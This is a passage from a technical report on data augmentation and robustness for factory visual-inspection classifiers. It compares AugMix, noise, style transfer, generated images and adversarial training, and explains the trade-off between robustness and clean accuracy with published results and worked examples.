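3. It draws one more random number, $m$, between 0 and 1, and blends the average with the untouched original.

In symbols, with $x$ as the original and $w_i$ as the weights:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x), \qquad (w_1,w_2,w_3)\sim \text{Dirichlet}(1,1,1), \quad m\sim\text{Beta}(1,1)$$

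These two distributions make every set of weights, and every value of $m$, equally likely. On average, the original picture makes up half of the result, so a scratch on the cap will usually remain visible, though faint displaced copies may appear nearby.

AugMix also changes what the model learns from each image. The program makes two mixtures of every original, and training penalises the model if its answers for the three versions differ. With $p$ as the model's list of class probabilities, the quantity that training reduces is:

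$$L(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\,p_1;\,p_2), \qquad \text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M] + \text{KL}[p_1\|M] + \text{KL}[p_2\|M]\big)$$

$L$ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, and $M$ is the average of the three lists of probabilities. $\text{KL}[p\|M]$ is the sum of $p\log(p/M)$ over the classes and measures how far $p$ is from $M$.

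Suppose a model gives a cap a 90% probability of being good in the original photograph, 80% in the first mixture and 40% in the second. The average is 70%, and JS is about 0.11. It would be 0 if the three probabilities were equal, and with two classes it cannot exceed 0.69. The term depends only on agreement, so it would not penalise a model that was equally wrong about a scratched cap in all three versions. Only $L$, which uses the true label, would push the model towards the right answer.

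Hendrycks and colleagues trained without any augmentation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, so they used no noise, blur, or changes to brightness, contrast or colour. Even so, a Wide-ResNet's error fell from 26.9% to 11.2% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 53.3% to 35.9% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks with and without the penalty, which helps separate its effect from that of the mixing. One of their datasets was ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet.

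| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| AugMix, mixing only | 95.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 52.3 |
| AugMix, mixing and penalty | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |

On the small CIFAR images, mixing accounted for most of the robustness gain. On larger photographs, which are closer to what an inspection camera produces, the penalty contributed more than mixing and also accounted for nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy. A buyer whose supplier uses AugMix should ask whether it includes the penalty. Some suppliers may leave it out because it requires the model to process three images for every original. The penalty also requires class probabilities, so it suits supervised models and has no obvious place in a detector like PatchCore, which only stores patches.

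### Noise and foreign patterns

Adding random noise to training images is an old way to prepare a model for a noisy sensor. For each image, the program picks a noise strength up to some maximum, then adds a separate random value to every pixel. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, found that noise over the whole image lowered clean accuracy, so they tried adding it only within a randomly placed square, which preserves fine detail in the rest of the image.

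The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a Wide-ResNet. Corruption error is relative to ordinary training, so 1.000 means no change and lower is better.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error | Corruption error, noise tests left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise over the whole image | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| Noise in a patch | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 |

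The last column, which leaves out the three noise corruptions, matters most here. By that measure, whole-image noise gained almost nothing, and it lost two points of clean accuracy. Noise in patches also helped with corruptions such as fog.

The title's claim did not hold in every case, however. On ImageNet, adding noise in patches lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.4% to 76.0%, while its mean corruption error fell from 75.3% to 71.4%. With the much deeper ResNet-200, clean accuracy went from 78.6% to 78.7% and mean corruption error fell from 67.5% to 60.4%.

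Adding noise of one fixed strength to every training image has another drawback. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained this way did best on images with almost exactly that much noise and worse on cleaner ones. Adding noise to only half of the images largely fixed this. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2% and robust accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%.

*PixMix* (2021) mixes training images with structured pictures rather than noise. It uses fractals and feature visualisations, which are images generated to show what a network responds to. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) compared five methods on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. PixMix had the lowest error, at 35.1%, compared with 59.1% for ordinary training. However, on a photograph of a smooth metal part, a faint fractal could easily be mistaken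 for a surface flaw.

NoisyMix uses AugMix with its penalty and adds noise and blending, both to the images and inside the network. The blending follows Mixup, which averages two training images and their labels. According to Siedel and colleagues, NoisyMix ranked first for corruption robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models.

### Using other networks to alter or create images

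The methods so far follow fixed rules, whereas DeepAugment passes each picture through an image-to-image network and disturbs the network's internal features. This produces some distortions that people would be unlikely to think of programming. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, DeepAugment raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.6% to 85.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 94.1%.

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture, usually a painting. In the version that Siedel and colleagues use, a pretrained network turns the photograph and the painting into features, $c$ and $s$. The program then gives each channel of the photograph's features the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the painting's:

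$$\text{AdaIN}(c,s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

A second network turns the result back into a picture. A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 blends the original features with the repainted ones, with 1 meaning full repainting. Objects keep their shape but get random textures, which forces the model to rely on shape. This suits tasks like telling cats from trucks, but it is less likely to help a plant whose defects are scratches and stains.

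The third approach creates new images. Siedel and colleagues used a million images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. The model generates images of a requested class, so each one comes with a label. On every pass through the training set, generated images replace a share of the originals, and the total number stays the same.

The full pipeline adds generated images to the training set, applies style transfer to some of the original and generated images, and uses TrivialAugment. On TinyImageNet, generated images alone raised clean accuracy from 61.95% to 73.37% and robust accuracy from 24.6% to 33.7%. Style transfer alone raised robust accuracy slightly more, to 34.8%, but clean accuracy only to 64.21%. All three together reached 73.07% clean accuracy and 48.0% robust accuracy.

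The large gain in clean accuracy on TinyImageNet probably comes partly from the generator having been trained on ImageNet, the larger dataset from which TinyImageNet is drawn. Its images therefore added information that the original training set lacked. A plant with 200 photographs of defective caps has no generator already trained on a million images of caps.

### Clean and robust scores side by side

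Siedel and colleagues ran most of these methods on the same network, so theirs is the most useful comparison of its kind. In the table, "familiar" refers to the 15 standard corruptions and "unfamiliar" to the set by Mintun and colleagues. Random erasing blanks out a rectangle of the image.

| Training | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 familiar | CIFAR-100 unfamiliar | TinyImageNet clean | TinyImageNet familiar |
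|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.43 | 48.11 | 46.66 | 61.95 | 24.67 |
| AugMix | 78.84 | 62.97 | 58.31 | 62.36 | 36.13 |
| AugMix + DeepAugment | 76.72 | 63.36 | 57.30 | 62.07 | 36.29 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.85 | 64.99 | 58.64 | 68.01 | 39.64 |
| TrivialAugment + erasing + noise | 81.82 | 71.16 | 61.25 | 69.23 | 40.33 |
| NoisyMix | 81.23 | 72.36 | – | 67.83 | 40.85 |
| Generated pictures only | 80.26 | 51.09 | 49.95 | 73.37 | 33.43 |
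| Full pipeline | 82.40 | 71.14 | 61.61 | 73.07 | 49.26 |
| Full pipeline + erasing + noise | 81.25 | 72.86 | 62.67 | 71.80 | 48.36 |

In nearly every row of the table, augmentation improves both robustness and clean accuracy over ordinary training. The exception is AugMix with DeepAugment, which lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-100, the elaborate pipeline and TrivialAugment with erasing and noise have nearly the same robust accuracy (71.14% and 71.16%). TrivialAugment reaches it without a generator or style transfer. On TinyImageNet, the pipeline leads by about nine points, with the help of the ImageNet generator.

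The pipeline also takes considerable tuning. Its main settings are the share of generated pictures, the shares of original and generated pictures to repaint, and the strength of the repainting. On all three datasets, robust accuracy peaked at a higher amount of repainting than clean accuracy did. Siedel and colleagues chose the settings with the highest average of the two. A plant that puts more weight on accuracy for ordinary images would use less repainting and get less robustness than the table shows. Adding erasing and noise to the pipeline involves the same trade-off. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.15 points.

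They also warn that their validation scores were inflated. They chose the settings on a held-back fifth of the training images, but the generator had already learned from those images, so its pictures resembled them. This made using a high share of generated pictures look better than it was. A plant that trains its own generator would need to keep the validation parts out of the generator's training too.

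Style transfer makes each training pass through the data take 2.6 to 2.7 times as long, increasing the time from 18 to 48 seconds on CIFAR-100 and from 33 to 86 seconds on TinyImageNet. NoisyMix slows training by a similar factor of 2.1 to 2.7. The slowdown occurs only in training, so the finished model inspects parts as fast as before.

Each result is the best of three training runs. This inflates every score, and it means that differences of a few tenths of a point, like several in the table, could easily reverse in another set of runs. The headline figures come from training for 600 passes instead of 300. The robust accuracy for TinyImageNet is 50.86% in the abstract but 50.15% in the table of final results. The ranking is the same either way, since NoisyMix reached only 41.31% with the same amount of training.

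### Why another comparison shows losses

Yoo and Yoon also published clean accuracies, and theirs are much less reassuring. The first row shows accuracy with ordinary training, and the other rows show the change from that in points. The last column shows error on ImageNet-C, so a negative change is an improvement. StyleAug is a form of style transfer.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error |
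|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.25 | 64.82 | 64.74 | 69.48 | 69.37 |
| AugMix | +5.35 | +5.58 | +0.34 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| RandAugment | +5.52 | +9.38 | +5.35 | −0.63 | −2.49 |
| PixMix | +5.50 | +9.86 | +2.23 | −2.62 | −7.86 |
| DeepAugment | −9.33 | −15.57 | +4.76 | −4.43 | −12.69 |
| StyleAug | +0.34 | −26.06 | −14.14 | −15.13 | +6.15 |

Most methods raise clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but all of them lower it on ImageNet. The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that augmentation raises clean accuracy when data are scarce and lowers it when data are plentiful.

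The CIFAR gains come mostly from a weak baseline. With ordinary training, Müller and Hutter got 96.16% on CIFAR-10 and 78.42% on CIFAR-100 from the same network Yoo and Yoon used, Wide-ResNet-40-2. Those scores are 6 and 14 points above Yoo and Yoon's baseline, and also above the best augmented results in the table, 95.77% and 74.68%. TrivialAugment added just 0.16 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.44 on CIFAR-100 to this stronger baseline. It's unclear why Yoo and Yoon's baseline is so low, since they describe their recipe as close to that of AugMix, which includes random cropping and mirroring.

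The comparison by Siedel and colleagues may have a milder form of the same problem. Their network is larger than Wide-ResNet-40-2, yet it reached only 94.61% on CIFAR-10 and 77.43% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training. Some of the 4.4 points that TrivialAugment added on CIFAR-100 probably made up for this weak baseline.

Dataset size is a better-supported explanation for the ImageNet losses. Yoo and Yoon trained the same small network, ResNet-18, for 50 passes on both TinyImageNet and ImageNet. RandAugment gained 5.35 points on TinyImageNet but lost 0.63 on ImageNet, while DeepAugment gained 4.76 on TinyImageNet but lost 4.43 on ImageNet. Kireev and colleagues found that the full AugMix gained 1.8 points with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, which also fits the pattern.

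But augmentation can also improve clean accuracy on a large dataset. Müller and Hutter found that TrivialAugment did so for the bigger ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet, as did Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also list a modern training recipe, which combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation, at 80.7% clean accuracy and 66.5% corruption error, compared with 75.7% and 76.7% for the older one. Yoo and Yoon's ImageNet results come from a single short run of a small network, so they show what can happen when a network has too little capacity or training time for the extra variety. The losses of 0.15 and 0.63 points may be due to chance.

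Small gains are also suspect. Yang and colleagues list a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix at 76.2% on ImageNet, half a point above their baseline. With ordinary training, the same network scored 76.4% for Lopes and colleagues and 77.2% for Müller and Hutter. The three baselines differ by up to 1.5 points, three times the apparent gain from AugMix.

Neither explanation covers the last two rows of the table. StyleAug lost 14 points or more on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Almost none of the StyleAug images in Yoo and Yoon's experiment were close to the originals, so the network had hardly any normal pictures to learn from. When Siedel and colleagues restyled only some of the CIFAR-100 images, clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points. DeepAugment's 80.92% on CIFAR-10 also seems to result from how the method was applied, since Kireev and colleagues obtained 94.1%.

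*An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) reports that in the RandAugment experiments on CIFAR-10, larger networks and larger datasets did best with stronger alterations. The suggested reason is that strong alterations of a small dataset obscure what the images have in common, so having few photographs is not a reason for a plant to use strong augmentation. A plant whose present model already uses sensible cropping, mirroring and training times should expect a gain in clean accuracy nearer to Müller and Hutter's 0.16 to 1.44 points than to Yoo and Yoon's 5 to 10.

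### Augmentations built from a site's own variation

Many of the changes that general methods simulate will never occur in a given plant. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) proposed randomising only the features that vary from site to site without affecting the label, and leaving alone those that help to determine it. For example, lamp brightness may differ between two production lines but has no connection with the quality of a cap, so it can be randomised. Gloss may also differ, but a dull patch can be a defect, so randomising gloss would destroy useful evidence.

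For some changes, such as dim light, a few lines of code may be enough. Others, such as grease on a lens, are hard to program, and a network can learn to imitate them from examples. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, tried this for snow and rain on traffic signs. Their generator $G(x,z)$ takes a clean picture $x$ and a code $z$, and returns the same sign in bad weather. Changing $z$ changes how the weather looks. The classifier $f$ then learns from these pictures, ideally from the hardest ones:

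$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}\; L\big(f(G(x,z)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the range of weather the engineers allow. Finding the hardest code exactly is impractical, so the team tested three shortcuts. The first needs the least computation and draws one code at random. The second draws ten and keeps the one with the highest penalty. The third needs the most computation and adjusts the code in ten small steps, each of which makes the picture harder for the current classifier.

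They trained a small network on 19,610 clean pictures of 14 types of sign, together with an altered copy of each, and averaged five runs. The table gives accuracy in the heaviest snow and rain when the generator was also set to the heaviest weather.

| Training | Heaviest snow | Heaviest rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | below 70% | 57.9% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% |
| Generator, one random code | 76.1% | 59.2% |
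| Generator, worst of ten codes | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| Generator, ten-step search | 75.8% | 62.8% |

The generator clearly helped in snow, where the random code did as well as the compute-heavy searches. In rain, the random code gained only 1.3 points over training on clean pictures. Milder training weather worked much better than the strongest setting, even in the heaviest rain. At the second of five strengths, the random code reached 66.1% there and the ten-step search 70.2%. The strength of the simulated weather therefore mattered more than the method of choosing the code.

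AugMix did worse than no augmentation, which is a useful warning about general methods, but the team tested it without its disagreement penalty. The generator also had a large advantage because it had learned the same kinds of weather that the test contained. That advantage is legitimate for a plant whose staff know its lenses get greasy, but it gives no assurance about changes the generator wasn't trained on. The dataset applies snow and rain artificially at five set strengths, so the experiment isn't a test in real weather. The paper shows clean accuracy only in charts, without giving figures.

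The idea suits a factory because the survey photographs can serve as examples for a generator. But a few hundred pictures may not be enough to train it, and engineers would have to check that it doesn't paint over defects along with the grease.

### How adversarial training differs

Adversarial training uses a similar formula for a different purpose. Instead of searching through kinds of weather, the program searches for the small change to the pixels that most increases the model's error, and then trains the model on the changed image. The change $\delta$ must stay within a limit $\varepsilon$:

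$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

A common limit for attacks on ImageNet models is 4/255, meaning each colour value can change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. People can barely see such a change. Yet in Yoo and Yoon's tests, an attack with half that limit made the ordinary ImageNet model wrong on 99.7% of images, and AugMix made no difference.

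Training a model to resist such attacks substantially lowers its clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Many of the CIFAR comparisons used similar rather than identical designs. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss was 14.0 points.

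Recent models still misclassify many attacked images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, on which one of the more robust models, a ConvNeXt, classified 75.0% of the clean images correctly and 53.6% of the attacked ones.

Adversarial training is designed to resist attacks, and at the usual perturbation limits it does little against ordinary corruptions such as those caused by ageing lamps. Kireev and colleagues found that a limit of 8/255 gave a robust accuracy of 73.8% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 74.6% of ordinary training. A limit of 1/255 raised it to 82.7% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. On ImageNet-100, basic adversarial training reached at best 48.4% robust accuracy, compared with 47.5% for ordinary training and 59.3% for the full AugMix. Adding a more refined form of adversarial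 training to AugMix raised robust accuracy from 59.3% to 61.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.4% to 87.1%.

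## Why clean accuracy falls in some cases and in some classes

Adversarial training nearly always lowers clean accuracy, and milder forms of augmentation sometimes do too. If the drop is inherent in the images, no supplier can promise robustness without it. If the training method causes it, a better method or more photographs might remove it. Mathematicians have proved results that seem to support each explanation. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how far apart the classes are.

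### A task in which the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a simple task in which no model can be both very accurate and resistant to attack. Each item belongs to class $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A model has one strong clue to the class, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

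When $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the strong clue is right 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a random number with a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak clues has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An accurate model will therefore rely on the weak clues.

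Now an attacker who knows the class shifts every clue by up to 0.06 in the wrong direction. The strong clue stays close to +1 or −1, so a model that uses it alone keeps its 95% accuracy. The average of the weak clues moves from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse, so the accuracy of a model that relies on it falls to 0.13%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every accurate model has this weakness. If a model's error rate on ordinary items is $\delta$, then for shifts of at least $2\eta$:

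$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$, so a model with 99% clean accuracy is right on at most 19% of attacked items. This is because some attacked items look exactly like ordinary items of the other class. If an item of class +1 has a correct strong clue, then after the attack its strong clue points to +1 and its weak clues to −1, just like an ordinary item of class −1 whose strong clue is wrong. Ordinary items with a wrong strong clue make up 5% of the supply. A model with a 1% error rate must classify at least four-fifths of them correctly, so it must misclassify at least four-fifths of the attacked items that look like them. It can therefore be right on at most 20% of the 95% of items whose strong clue is correct, which is 19% of all items. More training data would not help, because nothing distinguishes the two groups.

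The proof concerns an attacker who chooses each shift based on the item's class, which a factory's cameras and lamps don't do. If sensor noise shifted each weak clue at random by up to 0.06, the shifts would almost cancel out, and the average of the clues would still be right about 99.9% of the time.

A dimmer lamp could reduce accuracy more, because it might lower all the weak clues together. If each fell by 0.06, the averaging model would assign every item of class +1 to class −1, and its accuracy would drop to about 50%. Training on dim images would not fully solve the problem, since a dim item of class +1 has the same average as a bright item of class −1. The model would need another sign of the lamp's brightness, such as the background of the picture.

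### When the classes lie far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that common image sets don't resemble this artificial task. They call a set of images $r$-separated if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They measure distance as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

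| Image set | Usual limit on an attack | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance, test image to training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In every case, the smallest distance is more than twice the attack limit. (Yang and colleagues first left out a handful of images from the last two sets, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels.)

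They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any $r$-separated data. The classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. If someone alters an image by less than $r$, the image stays within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still picks the correct class.

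This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, whose proof covers different data. In their task, random variation makes the two classes overlap, and the attack is at least as large as the distance between the class averages. Both proofs concern worst-case changes of limited size.

But Yang and colleagues proved only that a suitable classifier exists. Building it would require knowing every possible image of each class, and a real network learns from a limited sample. When they applied standard adversarial training to a CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy on new images fell from 93.81% to 83.51%, although the network still classified 99.84% of the unaltered training images correctly.

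Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it from relying too much on any of them, recovered some of the lost clean accuracy. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout still gave a higher clean accuracy of 96.66%.

Robustness can also require a lot of data, even when classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows this for linear classifiers on a family of well-separated classes. The number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the number of input values, but the number needed for robustness grows in proportion to the number of input values, which can be in the millions for an inspection photograph.

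In their work on class separation distance, Siedel and colleagues tested the theory with random noise, which is closer to what a camera produces. Half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes is 0.106, so in principle noise up to that level need not reduce accuracy. They trained networks with different maximum noise levels, 20 times for each level.

| Maximum noise in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with test noise up to 0.106 |
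|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.68% | 59.26% |
| 0.03 | 91.31% | 74.14% |
| 0.07 | 88.65% | 88.26% |
| 0.106 | 86.05% | 88.19% |
| 0.15 | 81.99% | 84.18% |

Training with noise up to 0.01 gave the highest clean accuracy, 91.93%, but the gain of 0.25 points was too small to rule out chance. At 0.106, where in theory clean accuracy need not fall, it was 5.6 points lower than without noise. The distance between classes therefore did not help in choosing how much noise to use. The results in the table suggest stopping at 0.07, since going from there to 0.106 lowered clean accuracy by another 2.6 points without improving accuracy on noisy images.

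### When a defect is only a few pixels wide

Telling a good cap from a scratched one is harder than telling cats from trucks, since the two photographs may differ in only 20 pixels. Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two images by the largest difference at any pixel, regardless of how many pixels differ. If a scratch is 60 brightness levels out of 255 darker than the metal, the two images are 0.235 apart, slightly more than the smallest distance in CIFAR-10. If the scratch is faint, at 10 levels, the distance is 0.039. Half of that is less than the usual attack limit of 0.031, so the proof no longer applies.

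Most capture changes are also far larger than the attacks in these proofs. Dimming the lamps by 15% changes a pixel with a brightness of 200 by 30 levels, or 0.118. Moving the camera by one pixel shifts the edge of a bright cap against a dark background, which can change some pixels by 180 levels, or 0.71. Two photographs of the same good cap can therefore differ more than photographs of a good cap and a scratched one taken under identical conditions.

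The proof by Yang and colleagues therefore does not guarantee that a factory can avoid losing clean accuracy, but these distances do not show that a loss is unavoidable either. Suppose the metal has a brightness of 200 and the scratch 140. Dimming the lamps by 15% lowers these values to 170 and 119. The scratch is still clearly darker than the metal around it, so a model that compares neighbouring pixels can find it under either lighting.

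A loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable only if a good part under one condition can produce the same image as a defective part under another. This can happen when parts are rejected based on the size of a flaw. Suppose the plant rejects any cap with a scratch longer than 0.50 mm, and the camera slips 5% closer to the belt. A permitted scratch of 0.48 mm now looks about 0.505 mm long. If the frame shows the whole cap, the model can correct for the change because the cap looks larger too. If the frame shows only bare metal, the model can't distinguish this scratch from a longer one seen at the original distance. Blur can cause the same problem by erasing a fine scratch.

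More photographs don't help when alterations are large enough to change the correct answer. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes a proof by Min and colleagues that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy then remains even with unlimited data.

### How correctly labelled images can increase errors

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adding training images can increase a model's error on ordinary data, even when the added images are labeled correctly. A small regression example shows how.

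Suppose the true severity of a defect depends on three measurements from the image:

$$\text{severity} = 1\cdot a + 0\cdot b + 2\cdot c$$

The model has to learn the weights 1, 0 and 2 for $a$, $b$ and $c$. The only training example has $a = 0$, $b = 0$, $c = 1$ and a severity of 2, and many sets of weights fit it. In the analysis by Raghunathan and colleagues, the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which here is (0, 0, 2). Only the weight for $a$ is wrong.

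How much a wrong weight matters depends on how much its measurement varies among ordinary parts. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for $a$ and 10 for $b$. The average squared error is then:

$$1\cdot(\hat{\theta}_a-1)^2 + 10\cdot(\hat{\theta}_b-0)^2$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_a$ and $\hat{\theta}_b$ are the learned weights for $a$ and $b$. The weight for $c$ is already right, so it adds no error. When both learned weights are 0, the error is 1.

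Suppose we add an example with $a = 1$, $b = 1$, $c = 0$ and the correct severity, 1. The weights for $a$ and $b$ must now add up to 1, and the smallest weights that do are ½ and ½. This improves the weight for $a$, but the weight for $b$, which was right, is now wrong. Since $b$ varies so much, the error rises to $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$. The new example is correct, but it doesn't show whether $a$ or $b$ is responsible for the severity.

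A third example with $b = 1$, the other measurements at 0 and a severity of 0 would settle the matter. The weights would become (1, 0, 2) and the error would fall to zero. If $a$ and $b$ had both had a variance of 1, even the second example would have helped, by lowering the error from 1 to 0.5. In general, with $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ as the true weights (neither negative) and $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ as the variances, the second example does harm when:

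$$\lambda_b(\theta_a-3\theta_b) > \lambda_a(3\theta_a-\theta_b)$$

In the example, this is 10 > 3.

Raghunathan and colleagues found the same pattern in a curve-fitting task that is closer to augmentation. The true curve is a staircase, and a straight line through a few training points follows it well. They then added slightly shifted copies of each point at the same height, as augmentation does. The fitted curve now had to run flat through each cluster. To stay smooth, it swung far from the staircase where there were few points.

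If this explains why real networks lose clean accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training did shrink as the number of labelled images increased. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, however, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few training images, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were many. The effect of more data may therefore depend on the task and on the training set's initial size.

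In experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, less extreme augmentation with random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 95.1%. It also raised accuracy from 0.2% to 67.7% when each image was tested at the worst of many rotations and shifts.

Their remedy for the loss, robust self-training, uses unlabelled images. An ordinary model labels them, then a second model trains on the original and newly labelled images, along with altered versions of each. With 500,000 unlabelled images, this raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training still had better clean accuracy, at 95.2%, but self-training with rotations and shifts in place of attacks reached 95.8%.

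The method can use the unlabelled photographs a factory collects every day, but nearly all of them show good parts, and the first model will label any defect it misses as "good". The second model would then learn to repeat those misses.

### Small networks and unfamiliar clean images

A network can also be too small to learn both ordinary and altered images. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on handwritten digits, first normally and then with a strong form of adversarial training.

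| Network and training | Accuracy on unaltered training images | Clean accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, ordinary | 100.00% | 99.20% |
| Smaller, adversarial | 97.50% | 97.54% |
| Larger, ordinary | 100.00% | 99.51% |
| Larger, adversarial | 99.61% | 99.59% |

The smaller network lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy, while the larger one lost none. Engineers can use the middle column to help diagnose such a loss. If accuracy falls on the unaltered training images, as it did for the smaller network, the model is probably too small or its training too short. If accuracy on those images stays near 100% but falls on new images, as with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the more likely cause is a lack of varied data.

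Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that network size explains most published losses in clean accuracy, because modern networks are large enough to memorise images with random labels. But production-line models are often small so that they can keep up with the belt. *ForAug* (2025), a study of augmentation that composes new images in a controlled way, compares ten networks and five existing recipes. When the existing recipe was strong, larger networks gained more from adding the composed images. A small inspection model already trained with plenty of augmentation is therefore a poor candidate for more.

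Clean accuracy can also fall because augmentation leaves few training images unaltered. If the software independently applies each of five alterations with a probability of 80%, only about one image in 3,125 stays unaltered. Training reduces the average error over the images the model receives, so it gives almost no weight to accuracy on unaltered camera images.

Clean accuracy also seems to depend on how close the augmented images are to the originals. On CIFAR-100, Yoo and Yoon found that AugMix produced many images close to the originals, RandAugment and PixMix produced a few, and DeepAugment and StyleAug produced almost none. Only DeepAugment and StyleAug lowered clean accuracy there. On ImageNet, DeepAugment lowered clean accuracy even though its images were close to the originals, so distance cannot be the whole explanation.

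### Losses that the average hides

The example line's first retrained model was more accurate than the old one but missed twice as many defects. Retraining with augmentation could also raise accuracy while increasing missed defects even more. For example, it might cut false rejects from 198 to 99 a day but raise missed defects from 4 to 20.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| False rejects a day | 198 | 99 |
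| Misses a day | 4 | 20 |
| Total errors a day | 202 | 119 |
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 99.41% |
| Good parts passed | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Defective parts caught | 98% | 90% |

Accuracy improves by 0.42 points, but five times as many defective parts reach customers. The new model makes 99 fewer false rejects but 16 more misses, so it is worth using only if a miss costs less than about six false rejects, which will be true at few plants.

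The miss rate is also an average across defect types. If 150 of the 200 defective parts have dents and 50 have scratches, the old model might miss 3 dented parts and 1 scratched part, while the new one might miss 2 dented parts and 18 scratched ones. The new model would be slightly better at finding dents but would miss 36% of scratched parts.

Losses like this occur on public image sets. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun studied random cropping, which cuts out a random part of each training image and enlarges it. They varied the smallest permitted crop from 100% of the image down to 8%, and trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each setting. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

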